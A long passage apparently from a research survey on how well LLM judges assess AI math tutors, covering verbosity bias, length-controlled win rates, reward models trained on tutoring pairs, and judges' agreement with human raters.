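| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation test can't reveal verbosity bias by itself, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get every pair right. Such a judge would also score +1.00 on padding, and none of the five judges came close. With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer but still chose the complete answer in every truncation pair.

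These differences are uncertain because, with 50 pairs and few ties, each padding score has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 to 0.28 either way. Claude's lean could easily be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference is borderline. Also, 16 of the 50 answers meant to be expansions were shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 pairs the base answer counted as the longer one.

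Combining reasoning, a rubric and an order swap raised the preference for length in four of the five judges, and moved Claude from slightly preferring the shorter answer to slightly preferring the longer one. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward elaboration. But reasoning without the rubric had much the same effect on GPT-4o, so the rubric can't be the whole explanation. KMP-Dialogue's judge also works through criteria and writes an analysis before each verdict, so an evaluator should test it for verbosity bias with its full prompt, not a simplified one.

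Models that judge text about images have the same problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave them pairs in which one response was a wordier version of the other with the same meaning. Some judges strongly preferred the wordier one, and verbosity generally biased the judges more than the order of the responses did.

### Why another study found almost no bias

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between length and verdict when they tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 21 included all five of Soumik's judges, with correlations between 0.0009 and 0.0035, so the choice of models can't explain why the two studies disagree. Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to favour shorter answers in the padding test, had the highest correlation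 of the five.

However, the studies used different data and measures. Soumik's pairs had nearly the same content, so the judge had little besides length and style to compare. MT-Bench pairs contain answers from different models, and one may be longer but wrong, or shorter but much better. Those differences in quality can outweigh a modest preference for length. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and limited the models' built-in reasoning. Those limits may have reduced the bias they measured if reasoning tends to increase the preference for length, as it did in several of Soumik's judges.

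Even so, the result is puzzling. People often prefer longer responses too, so a judge that agrees with people should usually show some correlation with length. The correlations are also closer to zero than we would expect from chance alone. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet 17 of the 21 were below 0.005. The calculation may have pooled the two orders in a way that cancelled out any effect of length. Norman and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean verbosity bias has been solved.

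A better approach for natural pairs is to compare the judge with people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with people on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%, so people shared most of the judges' apparent preference for length. But the gap depended heavily on how much the lengths differed. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer response about as often as people did (0.2 percentage points less) when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long.

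Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer responses also differ in content, so the judges may have been overvaluing something else that tends to come with length. Either way, the practical problem for an evaluator is much the same. Turns in KMP-Dialogue average about 40 words, and a wordy tutor could easily write 80.

If people have already established which response in each pair is better, there is another option. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

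length bias = accuracy when the better response is longer − accuracy when the better response is shorter

A judge that was right 90% of the time when the longer response was better, and 70% of the time when the shorter one was better, would have a bias of 20 percentage points towards longer responses. This measure would suit tutoring well because it doesn't assume that the longer response is at least as good as the shorter one.

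### Why a longer response can be worse for a student

A student can only hold a few new things in mind at once. According to cognitive load theory, which describes how this limit affects learning, unnecessary information makes the important part harder to find and process. A student who is already confused has the least capacity to handle the extra information.

In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in conversations between university students and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. The students were taking a course on artificial intelligence and mostly wanted help with programming. A language model identified 1,718 moments when a student expressed confusion and labelled whether the student's next message showed understanding or more confusion.

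Students were less likely to show understanding in their next message, and more likely to express confusion again, after longer tutor responses. However, difficult questions probably produce both long responses and lasting confusion, so the length may not have caused the difference. Responses with an example, analogy or comparison were more likely to lead to understanding, which suggests that tutors should choose carefully what to add rather than write as little as possible.

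Teachers also seem to find AI feedback too long. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) found that teachers who edited such feedback usually shortened it while keeping most of its meaning. A judge that preferred the unedited versions would be disagreeing with those teachers.

The other danger is leakage, because the more a tutor explains, the more likely it is to include a step that the student should have worked out. In KMP-Dialogue's order-of-operations example, DeepSeek-V3 listed the rules, which made its response fuller but took away much of the challenge. A short response such as "It's 30" can leak too, so penalising length would be a poor substitute for checking what the response gives away.

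### Length and ratings of teaching quality

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which scored feedback from teaching assistants and language models, found a mild positive correlation between the length of feedback and its quality ratings. A very short comment may not have room to explain what went wrong, but many long comments were no better for being long. The paper suggests that length may explain much of why language models appeared to outperform human instructors in earlier comparisons.

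*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) found no detectable effect of length. The researchers analysed 2,444 responses to student mistakes in 296 dialogues from the BEA 2025 competition. Expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models had responded to the same mistakes. The researchers scored each response by adding up human labels for whether it identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made clear what the student should do next. They compared responses within each dialogue so that a difficult mistake could not make one tutor look worse than another.

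The language models wrote much longer responses than the experts. But once the analysis accounted for other features, the coefficient for length was only 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.128 to 0.261. The coefficient was 0.586 for pressing the student to check their answer and 0.209 for pressing them to explain their reasoning. The interval for length includes effects from a small harm to a modest benefit, which could be as large as the one for reasoning.

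There are two other reasons not to conclude that length is irrelevant. If a longer response scores higher because it has room for a useful question, the analysis attributes the higher score to the question, not the length. None of the four labels penalises giving away the answer, so a long response that does so could still get full marks.

Length mattered much more in a Stanford study of law teaching. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors of contract law from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions that students might ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Professors and two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, then answered them. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors chose which of two answers they would rather give a student, and they could not declare a tie. They preferred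 the AI answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time.

The researchers tested whether seven features of the text could predict these choices. Length was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.634. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Answers that were easier to read did worse, and so did those with more questions and scaffolding phrases.

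Length does not seem to explain all of the AI systems' advantage, because they won more often than the seven features together predicted. The researchers had also told the systems to write between 50 and 108 words, or up to 155 if the question required it. But those limits came from answers the professors had written at an earlier stage, so the AI answers may still have been longer than the ones they were compared with.

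The law study is a poor guide to what a mathematics tutor should do. A fuller answer will often be better for a student who asks a professor to explain a legal doctrine, but a student who has just made a mistake in multiplication may need only a hint. The study still shows that experts can prefer longer answers even when they judge blind, so making a judge agree with experts will not necessarily remove its preference for length.

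### Adjusting the win rate for length

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of general assistants. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate for it, which estimates how often a model would win if its responses were the same length as the baseline's. Applied to a tutor and a reference, the formula is

P(tutor wins) = σ(θ + φ tanh(*d* / *s*) + ψγ)

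where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), as in the Bradley–Terry model. θ is the tutor's general advantage over the reference, *d* is how much longer its response is, *s* is the standard deviation of those length differences, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The function tanh levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. γ represents the difficulty of the student turn, and ψ how much difficulty affects the tutor's advantage.

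The evaluator fits the formula to the judge's verdicts, then sets *d* to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose θ and ψ are both zero, φ is 0.8, and the tutor's responses are usually longer than the references by one standard deviation. The tutor would win about 65% of those comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

Borisov and colleagues report that the correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate with longer responses and brought its ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes. This is good evidence that the correction works for general assistants, though it is weakened by the fact that people also favour longer responses. It doesn't show whether the corrected ranking reflects better teaching.

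The correction can also remove a real difference in quality. In Soumik's truncation test, the full answer should win, but its wins could be discounted as an effect of length. The same could happen to a tutor that wrote more because it demonstrated every step when the instructions called for Modelling.

In tutoring, correcting for length can also wrongly raise a score. If a judge correctly marks a tutor down for rambling, φ will be negative. If φ were −0.8 and the tutor's longer responses won only 35% of their comparisons, the correction would raise its score to 50% and hide the weakness the judge had found. An evaluator should therefore publish both the raw and corrected win rates and read some of the pairs that account for the difference.

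### Matching lengths and instructing the judge

Another approach is to compare responses of similar length. Borisov and colleagues describe AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the length of the reference to that of the response under test. Results from Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that this should work, since their judges showed no excess preference for length on overall quality when the two responses differed in length by no more than a quarter.

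For tutoring, an evaluator could prepare a short, a medium and a long reference for each student turn, and compare the tutor's response with the one closest in length. But a response that was far too long would then be compared with a reference that was also too long, and could win. A simpler option is to keep the original references and report a separate win rate for pairs of similar length. If a tutor wins 70% of all pairs but only 50% of those, its advantage depends on its longer responses, and the evaluator can check whether the extra text helps.

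The simplest approach is to tell the judge to ignore length, as KMP-Dialogue does except on criteria about conciseness or completeness. There is much less evidence that this works. Soumik found no strategy that reduced the preference for padding in all the judges, but the main strategies used reasoning, rubrics and order swaps rather than a direct instruction about length. The law study's judge prompt instead lists concision as part of clarity, but the researchers did not test that wording separately.

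It may help to tell the judge what counts as wasted text. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues asked their human raters to judge conciseness by whether the tutor was making progress, not by how many words it used. One of their examples of poor conciseness is a tutor that repeatedly tells a stuck student to think about what to do next. Each message is short, but the conversation makes no progress. Their instructions allow repetition if the student is making progress.

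An evaluator can test such an instruction by adding encouragement to some tutor responses and a useful hint to others, then having the judge compare each longer response with its original, with and without the instruction. If the instruction works, the responses with added encouragement should stop winning and those with an added hint should keep winning. If both stop winning, the instruction has only made the judge favour shorter responses.

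## Can a language-model judge recognise better teaching?

A judge that ignores order and padding could still prefer the worse teaching. Testing for this requires pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Bridge provides such pairs because an expert teacher rewrote each novice tutor's response. For MathTutorBench, Macina and colleagues tested judges on 482 of these pairs in 2025. They counted a judge as correct when it preferred the expert's version, so guessing would score about 50%.

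### Experts against novices

The researchers tried three prompted judges, all from 2024: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Prometheus 2, a small model trained specifically to assess text. They used a short prompt and a longer one, in which they told the judge to look for nudges, questions and hints and not to reward a response for revealing the full answer. No judge reached 70% with either prompt.

Two general reward models did only slightly better than chance, although both had scored well at predicting which chat responses people prefer. Macina and colleagues suspect that what makes a chat response better differs from what makes a teaching response better.

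The researchers then trained their own reward model from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. The reward model chose the expert's response 84% of the time, and MathTutorBench uses it to calculate win rates against human teachers.

### What the reward model learned

The reward model learned from about 8,100 pairs of responses, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same conversation. They came from two sources:

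- **MRBench** supplied 4,521 pairs. This is the set of tutor responses that Maurya and colleagues had people label on eight qualities, such as guidance and tone. The preferred response had more of the desired labels.
- **MathDial** supplied 3,615 pairs. The preferred response was a question that a teacher had asked early in the conversation, and the rejected one came from the written solution to the problem.

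For each pair, the model gives the preferred response a score *r*₁ and the rejected response a score *r*₂. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a ranking loss:

loss = −ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *m*)

If *m* is zero, σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss therefore falls most when training corrects pairs that the model scores in the wrong order.

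The optional margin, *m*, is the difference in the number of desired qualities between the two responses, so a response that is better in many ways has to outscore the other by more. When the researchers added the margin to training on the MRBench pairs, the scores spread further apart, but accuracy hardly changed (79%, compared with 80% without it).

The source of the pairs mattered more. MathDial alone gave 77%, MRBench alone 80%, and the two together 84%. A much larger set of 22,753 pairs, which software generated from word problems and their solutions, gave only 60%.

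One of the paper's examples shows what the model rewards. Margaret is making two sandwiches for each of 24 people, using one small croissant per sandwich, and croissants cost $8 a dozen. She needs 48 croissants, which cost $32. The student correctly works out that there are 48 sandwiches, but then assumes that each one needs two croissants and gets $64. These are some of the scores:

| Response | Score |
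|---|---|
| GPT-4o says that $64 is correct | −4.25 |
| The human teacher says that she needs 4 dozen, so the cost is 8 × 4 | −1.91 |
| SocraticLM asks how many sandwiches Margaret has to make | 4.59 |
| LearnLM asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| SocraticLM, with a longer prompt, asks how many croissants each sandwich needs | 7.66 |

The model gives its highest score to the question that addresses the student's mistake. But it scores LearnLM's question almost as highly, even though that question is about a step the student got right. The paper wrongly describes LearnLM's question as pointing to the exact error. One example can't show how often this happens, but we might expect it from the MathDial pairs, because a model could judge them correctly just by preferring questions to pieces of a solution. A tutor that asks plausible questions about the wrong step could therefore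 get a high win rate.

### Is the test too easy?

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) object that the novices in Bridge often wrote generic feedback, such as telling the student to try again. A judge can learn to reject such responses without having learned much about teaching.

Macina and colleagues' own results support this objection. The team also trained small classifiers that each looked for one quality. The classifier that checked only whether the student would know what to do next chose the expert's response 78% of the time, more often than any of the prompted judges did. In MRBench, people found a clear next step in 76% of expert responses but in only one of the 60 novice responses.

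The test is also a poor check on whether a judge can spot answer leakage. A classifier that looked only for leakage chose the expert 39% of the time, probably because most novices didn't reveal the answer either. But GPT-4 revealed it in 47% of its MRBench responses. A judge could learn to recognise a vague novice and still miss answer leakage, which is more typical of AI tutors.

However, if the test is easy, the prompted judges' scores look worse, because they scored below 70% on pairs where simply checking for a next step could often identify the better response.

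### A test with closer pairs

Petukhova and Kochmar built a harder test from MRBench, in which seven language models and one or two human tutors respond to the same student. They first scored each response out of 4.55 by weighting its labels, with the most weight on guidance, coherence and locating the mistake. Four people then compared pairs of responses, mostly with scores within half a point of each other. All four had at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing, but the researchers did not require teaching experience.

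After a first round, the four discussed their choices and agreed on an order of priorities, from most to least important:

1. The response is factually correct, relevant and consistent with what the student said.
2. It shows that there is a mistake and where it is.
3. It provides scaffolding and gives the student something to do.
4. It addresses the student's main misunderstanding.
5. It does not reveal the final answer.
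6. It is clear and follows from the student's message.

The order allows for exceptions. For example, if scaffolding has already failed, the tutor should give the solution.

Ranking qualities by priority can decide between two responses that would tie if every quality counted equally. In one pair, a student has to name a five-sided shape. A Claude model asks the student to recall the right prefix, while the human expert is more encouraging but gives away part of the answer. With equal weights, the responses tie because the expert's better tone makes up for the less useful next step. Petukhova and Kochmar consider the Claude response more actionable, and their list of qualities does not include tone.

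But people don't always follow such an order strictly. In another example, a student says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. One tutor reminds the student to multiply before adding, and another says "Great try! What was your first step?" The reminder makes the mistake much clearer, so it should win on the second priority, but the annotators preferred the question because it provided scaffolding.

Their choice looks right, for a reason not given in the paper. A student who added first would get 6 × 11 = 66, not 99. The student may also have misread the 6 as a 9, since 9 × 11 is 99, or may have done something else. The cause is unclear, so it makes sense for the tutor to ask.

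The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 337 pairs that people had judged. They tried four prompts: a basic prompt, one with short guidelines, one that gave the order of priorities, and one that turned the priorities into a checklist. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 66%. The short guidelines worked best, so spelling out the priorities in detail did not help these models. Combining the three models' verdicts gave an accuracy of 67%.

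No judge could be expected to score 100% on this test, because the annotators sometimes disagreed. In one problem, Jason has to drive 120 miles in an hour and a half. He has driven for half an hour at 60 miles per hour, and the student thinks he can continue at that speed. Three annotators preferred a tutor that asked whether driving at 60 the whole way would get him there on time. The fourth preferred a more direct reminder that he has only an hour left. If the majority's choice counts as correct, a judge that agrees with the fourth annotator is marked wrong, even though its choice is reasonable. Some of the other pairs had only one annotator, so a few of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes by the annotator.

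### Does training still help?

Petukhova and Kochmar also trained reward models on the weighted scores. They added pairs that differed in only one quality by having Claude Sonnet 4 make small edits to MRBench responses that improved or worsened that quality. A model with 0.5 billion parameters was right 68% of the time when trained on the weighted scores alone. Adding pairs in which the edit made the mistake clearer raised this to 74%.

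The 74% is probably a little too high. The researchers tried 14 such additions and scored them all on the same human-judged pairs. The results ranged from 67% to 74%, so the best one may be partly due to luck. Two larger models reached only 70% with the same training data. The comparison with the prompted judges isn't exact either. The reward models' test had 414 pairs, including some whose winner the researchers inferred from other verdicts. The prompted judges could also declare a tie, which a reward model almost never does.

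MathTutorBench's reward model scored 83% on a fresh set of 181 Bridge pairs but only 69% on the closer pairs, even though its training on MRBench may have given it an advantage there. This is strong evidence that the expert–novice test was easier. The results also suggest that training helps much less when the responses are close. On Bridge, the trained model beat the prompted judges by more than 14 points, but on the closer pairs, the two trained models beat the combined judges by only about 2 and 7 points.

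### Which qualities are hard to judge?

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what the judges got wrong, but pointwise scores for each quality can.

The earliest results are hard to interpret. In 2024, Maurya and colleagues had Prometheus 2 and the small model Llama 3.1 8B label the responses in MRBench, then measured how well the models' labels correlated with people's. Most of the correlations were negative, and the researchers concluded that the judges were unreliable. But a judge that couldn't distinguish good teaching from bad should have a correlation near zero. When Prometheus 2 rated the guidance in novice responses, the correlation was −0.72, so it seems to have ranked the responses fairly well but in reverse.

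The scoring scale may explain this. The prompt told the judge to give a 1 for "yes" and a 3 for "no", and the judge could easily have treated higher scores as better. The human labels may also have been coded in the opposite direction when the researchers calculated the correlations. Neither explanation fully accounts for the results, since the correlations for how human a response sounded were mostly positive, though weak. We can infer little about today's judges from these figures.

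The BEA competition of 2025 provides better evidence. Kochmar and colleagues gave the teams 2,476 labelled responses to learn from and tested them on 1,547 others. The main score was macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases for each label and averages the scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best scores were 0.72 for whether the response identifies the mistake, 0.60 for whether it locates it, and 0.58 for whether it gives useful guidance.

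Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best scores rose to 0.92 for identifying the mistake and 0.84 for locating it. The systems usually detected when a response did nothing about the mistake, but were less reliable at judging whether it did enough.

Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *AITutor-EvalKit*, later ran GPT-5 on the same test and compared it with a small model that they had trained on the competition's labels:

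| Quality | GPT-5 accuracy | Trained model accuracy | GPT-5 macro F1 | Trained model macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 67% | 86% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Locates the mistake | 68% | 67% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gives useful guidance | 70% | 63% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Makes the next step clear | 58% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

GPT-5 did better at judging guidance than every team in the competition. Its accuracy at judging whether a response identified the mistake was lower than the 74% it would have got by always answering "yes", so it must have failed to answer "yes" for some responses where people did.

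GPT-5 may have understood the teaching but applied a stricter standard than the annotators did. A tutor who asks about the student's first step implies that something is wrong without saying so, and reasonable people could label that differently. The trained model had seen thousands of examples of how these annotators used the labels.

### When a tutor answers its own question

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a judge's mistake. The benchmark tests whether AI tutors teach students from different backgrounds equally well, and its judge is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Three annotators refined the definition of each quality over four workshops, and the researchers then compared the judge's assessments with theirs on 180 tutor turns.

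The judge's agreement with human annotators was 1.00 on tone, 0.94 on recognising mistakes and 0.87 on leakage, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was lowest, at 0.79, on scaffolding and on whether the student had a real next step. The annotators' agreement with one another on those two qualities was only slightly higher, at 0.81.

In the example, a student is trying to name the state of water between liquid and gas, and guesses "supercritical". The tutor says that it is called a supercritical fluid and asks whether the student can recall why, then immediately says that the name has to do with passing a critical point. The judge credited the tutor with scaffolding and with giving the student something to do. The annotators credited it with neither, because it had answered its own question and left the student nothing to work out.

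The judge's instructions were not to count such questions. Zhao and colleagues think the judge reacted to the question mark and the words "Can you recall" without accounting for what was left for the student to do. They had limited the judge's reasoning, so a judge allowed to reason for longer might have avoided the error.

The researchers argue that this error doesn't affect their fairness results, because it raises the scores of both groups of students equally. But it can bias a comparison with a reference response. If a tutor often answers its own questions and the reference does not, the error will help only the tutor.

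Other studies also find that tone is easy to judge, but their findings on mistakes differ. In a 2025 pilot, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis compared the judgements of Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash with those of 12 people (*Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*). Agreement averaged 0.97 on tone, but was typically only about 0.20 on whether the tutor had identified a mistake. The pilot used six dialogues, all written by GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues had also defined in detail what counts as a student's mistake, which may explain much of the difference.

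In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with experience tutoring mathematics rated responses. Their ratings correlated with a language model's at 0.87 for how caring the responses were, but at 0.62 for how useful they were. Judges seem most reliable on a quality that matters relatively little, since Petukhova and Kochmar gave tone a weight of 0.05 in their scores and guidance a weight of 1.

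### Would newer judges do better?

These accuracies do not show the limit of what judges can do in late 2026. The prompted judges in the expert–novice test came out in 2024, and those that Petukhova and Kochmar tested came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025. No published study appears to have rerun either test with current models.

Researchers still rely on the old results. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) cites Prometheus 2's poor correlations as evidence that LLM judges are unreliable on detailed teaching qualities. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues were still using MathTutorBench's reward model to score Sherpa. A current model might well be a better judge. Testing this would be inexpensive, because running both sets of pairs in both orders would take fewer than 1,700 judgements.

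*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from newer judges. It compares a tutor built from several specialised models with a simpler one that gave answers immediately. Six human experts and six LLM judges, including ChatGPT-5.2, each compared 24 pairs. The experts chose the specialised tutor 91.7% of the time and the LLM judges 79.2%. The LLM judges evidently detected the difference, though less consistently than the experts. These totals don't show whether the judges and experts agreed on individual pairs.

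That comparison was also between very different tutors, and current models may be harder to tell apart. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used a small trained evaluator to score four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. All four scored above 91% on identifying the mistake, but between 46.5% and 63.5% on making the next step clear. A judge that can only detect whether a tutor identified the mistake would find little difference between them.

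When responses are very close in quality, people may not agree on a winner either. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI in language teaching, practitioners compared expert-reviewed reference answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They preferred the references 51.3% of the time, far short of the benchmark's 70% target. They could not declare a tie, so some may have been guessing. To test a judge on pairs like these, a researcher would need other evidence of which response was better, such as what the student could do afterwards.

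## How closely do judges agree with human raters?

Shi and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of five people on part of KMP-Dialogue. The verdicts matched 89.8% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that the judge was a reliable substitute for human raters. That rate is much higher than the 58% to 66% that prompted judges scored on Petukhova and Kochmar's closely matched pairs. But an agreement rate also depends on who the human raters are, how often they agree with one another, and how many matches would occur by chance.

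### KMP-Dialogue's human check

The check used 300 randomly chosen test cases, with responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and LearnLM 2.0 Flash. The researchers divided the cases into two sets and gave each set to two raters, who worked independently. A fifth person settled any disagreements. The researchers then treated the human verdicts as correct and counted how often the judge matched them.

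The raters saw the pairs without labels, while the judge saw them with labels, so the agreement rate might have been higher if both had seen the same version.

The raters were the same five first- and second-year computer science PhD students who had checked the plans behind the references. The researchers considered the students' technical background well suited to checking school mathematics, but an experienced teacher might notice other things, such as a hint that a ten-year-old wouldn't understand. The students might also have recognised some references, though probably not often, because they had checked so many plans.

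These are the composite scores again, with the two halves that make them up and the agreement rates, as percentages:

| Tutor | General criteria: judge | General criteria: people | Principles: judge | Principles: people | Composite: judge | Composite: people | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 87.1 |
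| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 61.8 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 89.7 |

On the general criteria, the judge's win rates were all within a point of the human raters'. The differences were larger on the teaching principles, where the judge's win rate was 4.8 points lower than the human raters' for Claude and 2.5 points higher for LearnLM.

The judge scores DeepSeek-V3 1.1 points above Claude, while the human raters put Claude 0.6 points ahead. If the 300 cases were split evenly, each tutor's score comes from about 100 responses and has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points. Gaps this small can't show which of the two is better, or whether the judge ranked them wrongly. Both the judge and the human raters put LearnLM at least 13 points behind the other two, a gap that is much less likely to be chance.

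The paper reports how often the judge agreed with human raters on the separate criteria, but not on the overall verdict. All three tutors in this check beat the references more often than not, so the check doesn't show how well the judge assesses a weak tutor such as SocraticLM, which usually loses.

### How much of the agreement is luck?

Two raters who both say "win" most of the time will often agree even if neither has read the responses. Kappa corrects for this:

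kappa = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the agreement rate and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

To calculate *pₑ*, we need to know how often each rater gives each verdict. Shi and colleagues don't publish these shares for the human check, so assume that the judge and the people each gave 75% wins, 20% losses and 5% ties. By chance, both would say "win" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of cases, "lose" in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%, and "tie" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 60.5%, and

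kappa = (0.898 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) = 0.74

Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement. On these assumptions, the judge did much better than chance. A judge that answered "win" every time would have matched the human raters on 75% of verdicts, but its kappa would be zero.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares. The same agreement rate of 89.8% gives these values:

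| Wins, losses, ties (assumed) | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 45.5% | 0.81 |
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 60.5% | 0.74 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 81.7% | 0.44 |

Comparing agreement rates from different benchmarks is misleading because a judge will usually agree with human raters more often when the tutor nearly always wins than when it is about as good as the reference, even if the judge is no better at telling good teaching from bad in the first case.

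Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is very common, because few cases then test the judge on the others. It also counts every disagreement equally, although calling a loss a win is a worse mistake than calling a tie a win. A table comparing the judge's verdicts with the human raters' would show which mistakes the judge made and let readers calculate kappa themselves.

### Verdicts, win rates and rankings

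A judge can disagree with people about many individual responses and still give a tutor the right win rate. In KMP-Dialogue's check, the judge disagreed with human raters on 12.9% of verdicts about Claude, but the composite differed by only 2.6 points, so most of the judge's mistakes must have cancelled out.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who reads the lost comparisons to find out what to fix needs each verdict to be right. Someone who wants to know how often a tutor beats the reference only needs the judge's mistakes in the tutor's favor to be as common as its mistakes against it. Someone choosing between two tutors can use a judge that is too generous to both, as long as it ranks them correctly.

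*DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of language-model judges and human raters agreeing on win rates. The researchers are not the group that built EduFair-Bench. Their tutor keeps a record of each student's weaknesses and uses it to adapt its explanations and practice questions. They compared it with a basic tutor running on the same language model, in conversations with simulated university students.

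Ten student annotators compared the two tutors on 45 sessions, nine from each of five subject areas. Two annotators read each session without knowing which tutor was which, and the tutors appeared in random order. They compared the tutors on ten measures, including personalisation, logical depth and the quality of the practice questions. The LLM judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A DeepTutor win was the most common outcome on all ten measures, for both the people and the judge. The two also tended to prefer DeepTutor most strongly on the same measures, with a correlation of 0.82 between their win rates.

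Zhao and colleagues calculated this correlation from ten pairs of win rates, one pair for each measure, rather than from the 450 individual results, so it doesn't show how often the judge agreed with people. Suppose that on one measure the people and the judge each preferred DeepTutor in 27 of the 45 sessions. Their win rates would be identical even if they agreed on only 9 sessions. This would happen if the judge chose the basic tutor in 18 of the sessions where the people chose DeepTutor, and DeepTutor in all 18 where the people chose the basic tutor. Real raters are unlikely to disagree that badly, but the correlation can't rule it out.

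A correlation also doesn't measure constant differences between the judge and people. If the judge's win rates were all 20 points higher than people's, the correlation would still be 1. The reported correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only ten measures. Even if we treat the measures as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96.

When the two annotators chose differently, the researchers recorded a tie, so a high tie rate can reflect disagreement rather than indifference. If each annotator independently preferred DeepTutor 70% of the time and never declared a tie, the combined result would be 49% wins, 9% losses and 42% ties. A judge that also preferred DeepTutor 70% of the time would match each annotator's win rate but appear 21 points too generous compared with the combined result.

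The annotators also used the judge's definitions of the ten measures. A response scores higher on "vividness", for instance, if it varies its presentation with lists, tables and equations. If people and a judge agree that DeepTutor's responses are more vivid in this sense, that shows they understood the definition in the same way, not that the tables helped anyone learn.

Judges reach the same broad conclusions as human raters most easily when the differences between tutors are large. In *ExplainRoute*, Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested several versions of a programming tutor that asks students to explain a line of code. Their LLM judge gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 to a version that could see the student's explanation and chose its strategy accordingly, and 2.8 to one that couldn't see it. Two versions that each used a fixed strategy scored 4.6 and 4.7. Teaching assistants who rated a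 sample of 40 cases, without knowing which version was which, also found that seeing the student's explanation helped and that choosing a strategy for each student had no advantage over a fixed one. A judge can be useful for decisions like these even if it isn't precise enough to rank two tutors a tenth of a point apart.

### The same tutor in front of different teachers

In *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges, teachers recruited online and a few carefully chosen expert teachers about the same tutor. They had built the tutor to pick a teaching strategy that suits the student's personality. For example, it might give an anxious student more encouragement and an outgoing one some role-play. They compared it with two simpler tutors, one of which also knew the student's personality but had no list of strategies. A language model played third-grade students who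 were describing a picture or discussing a story.

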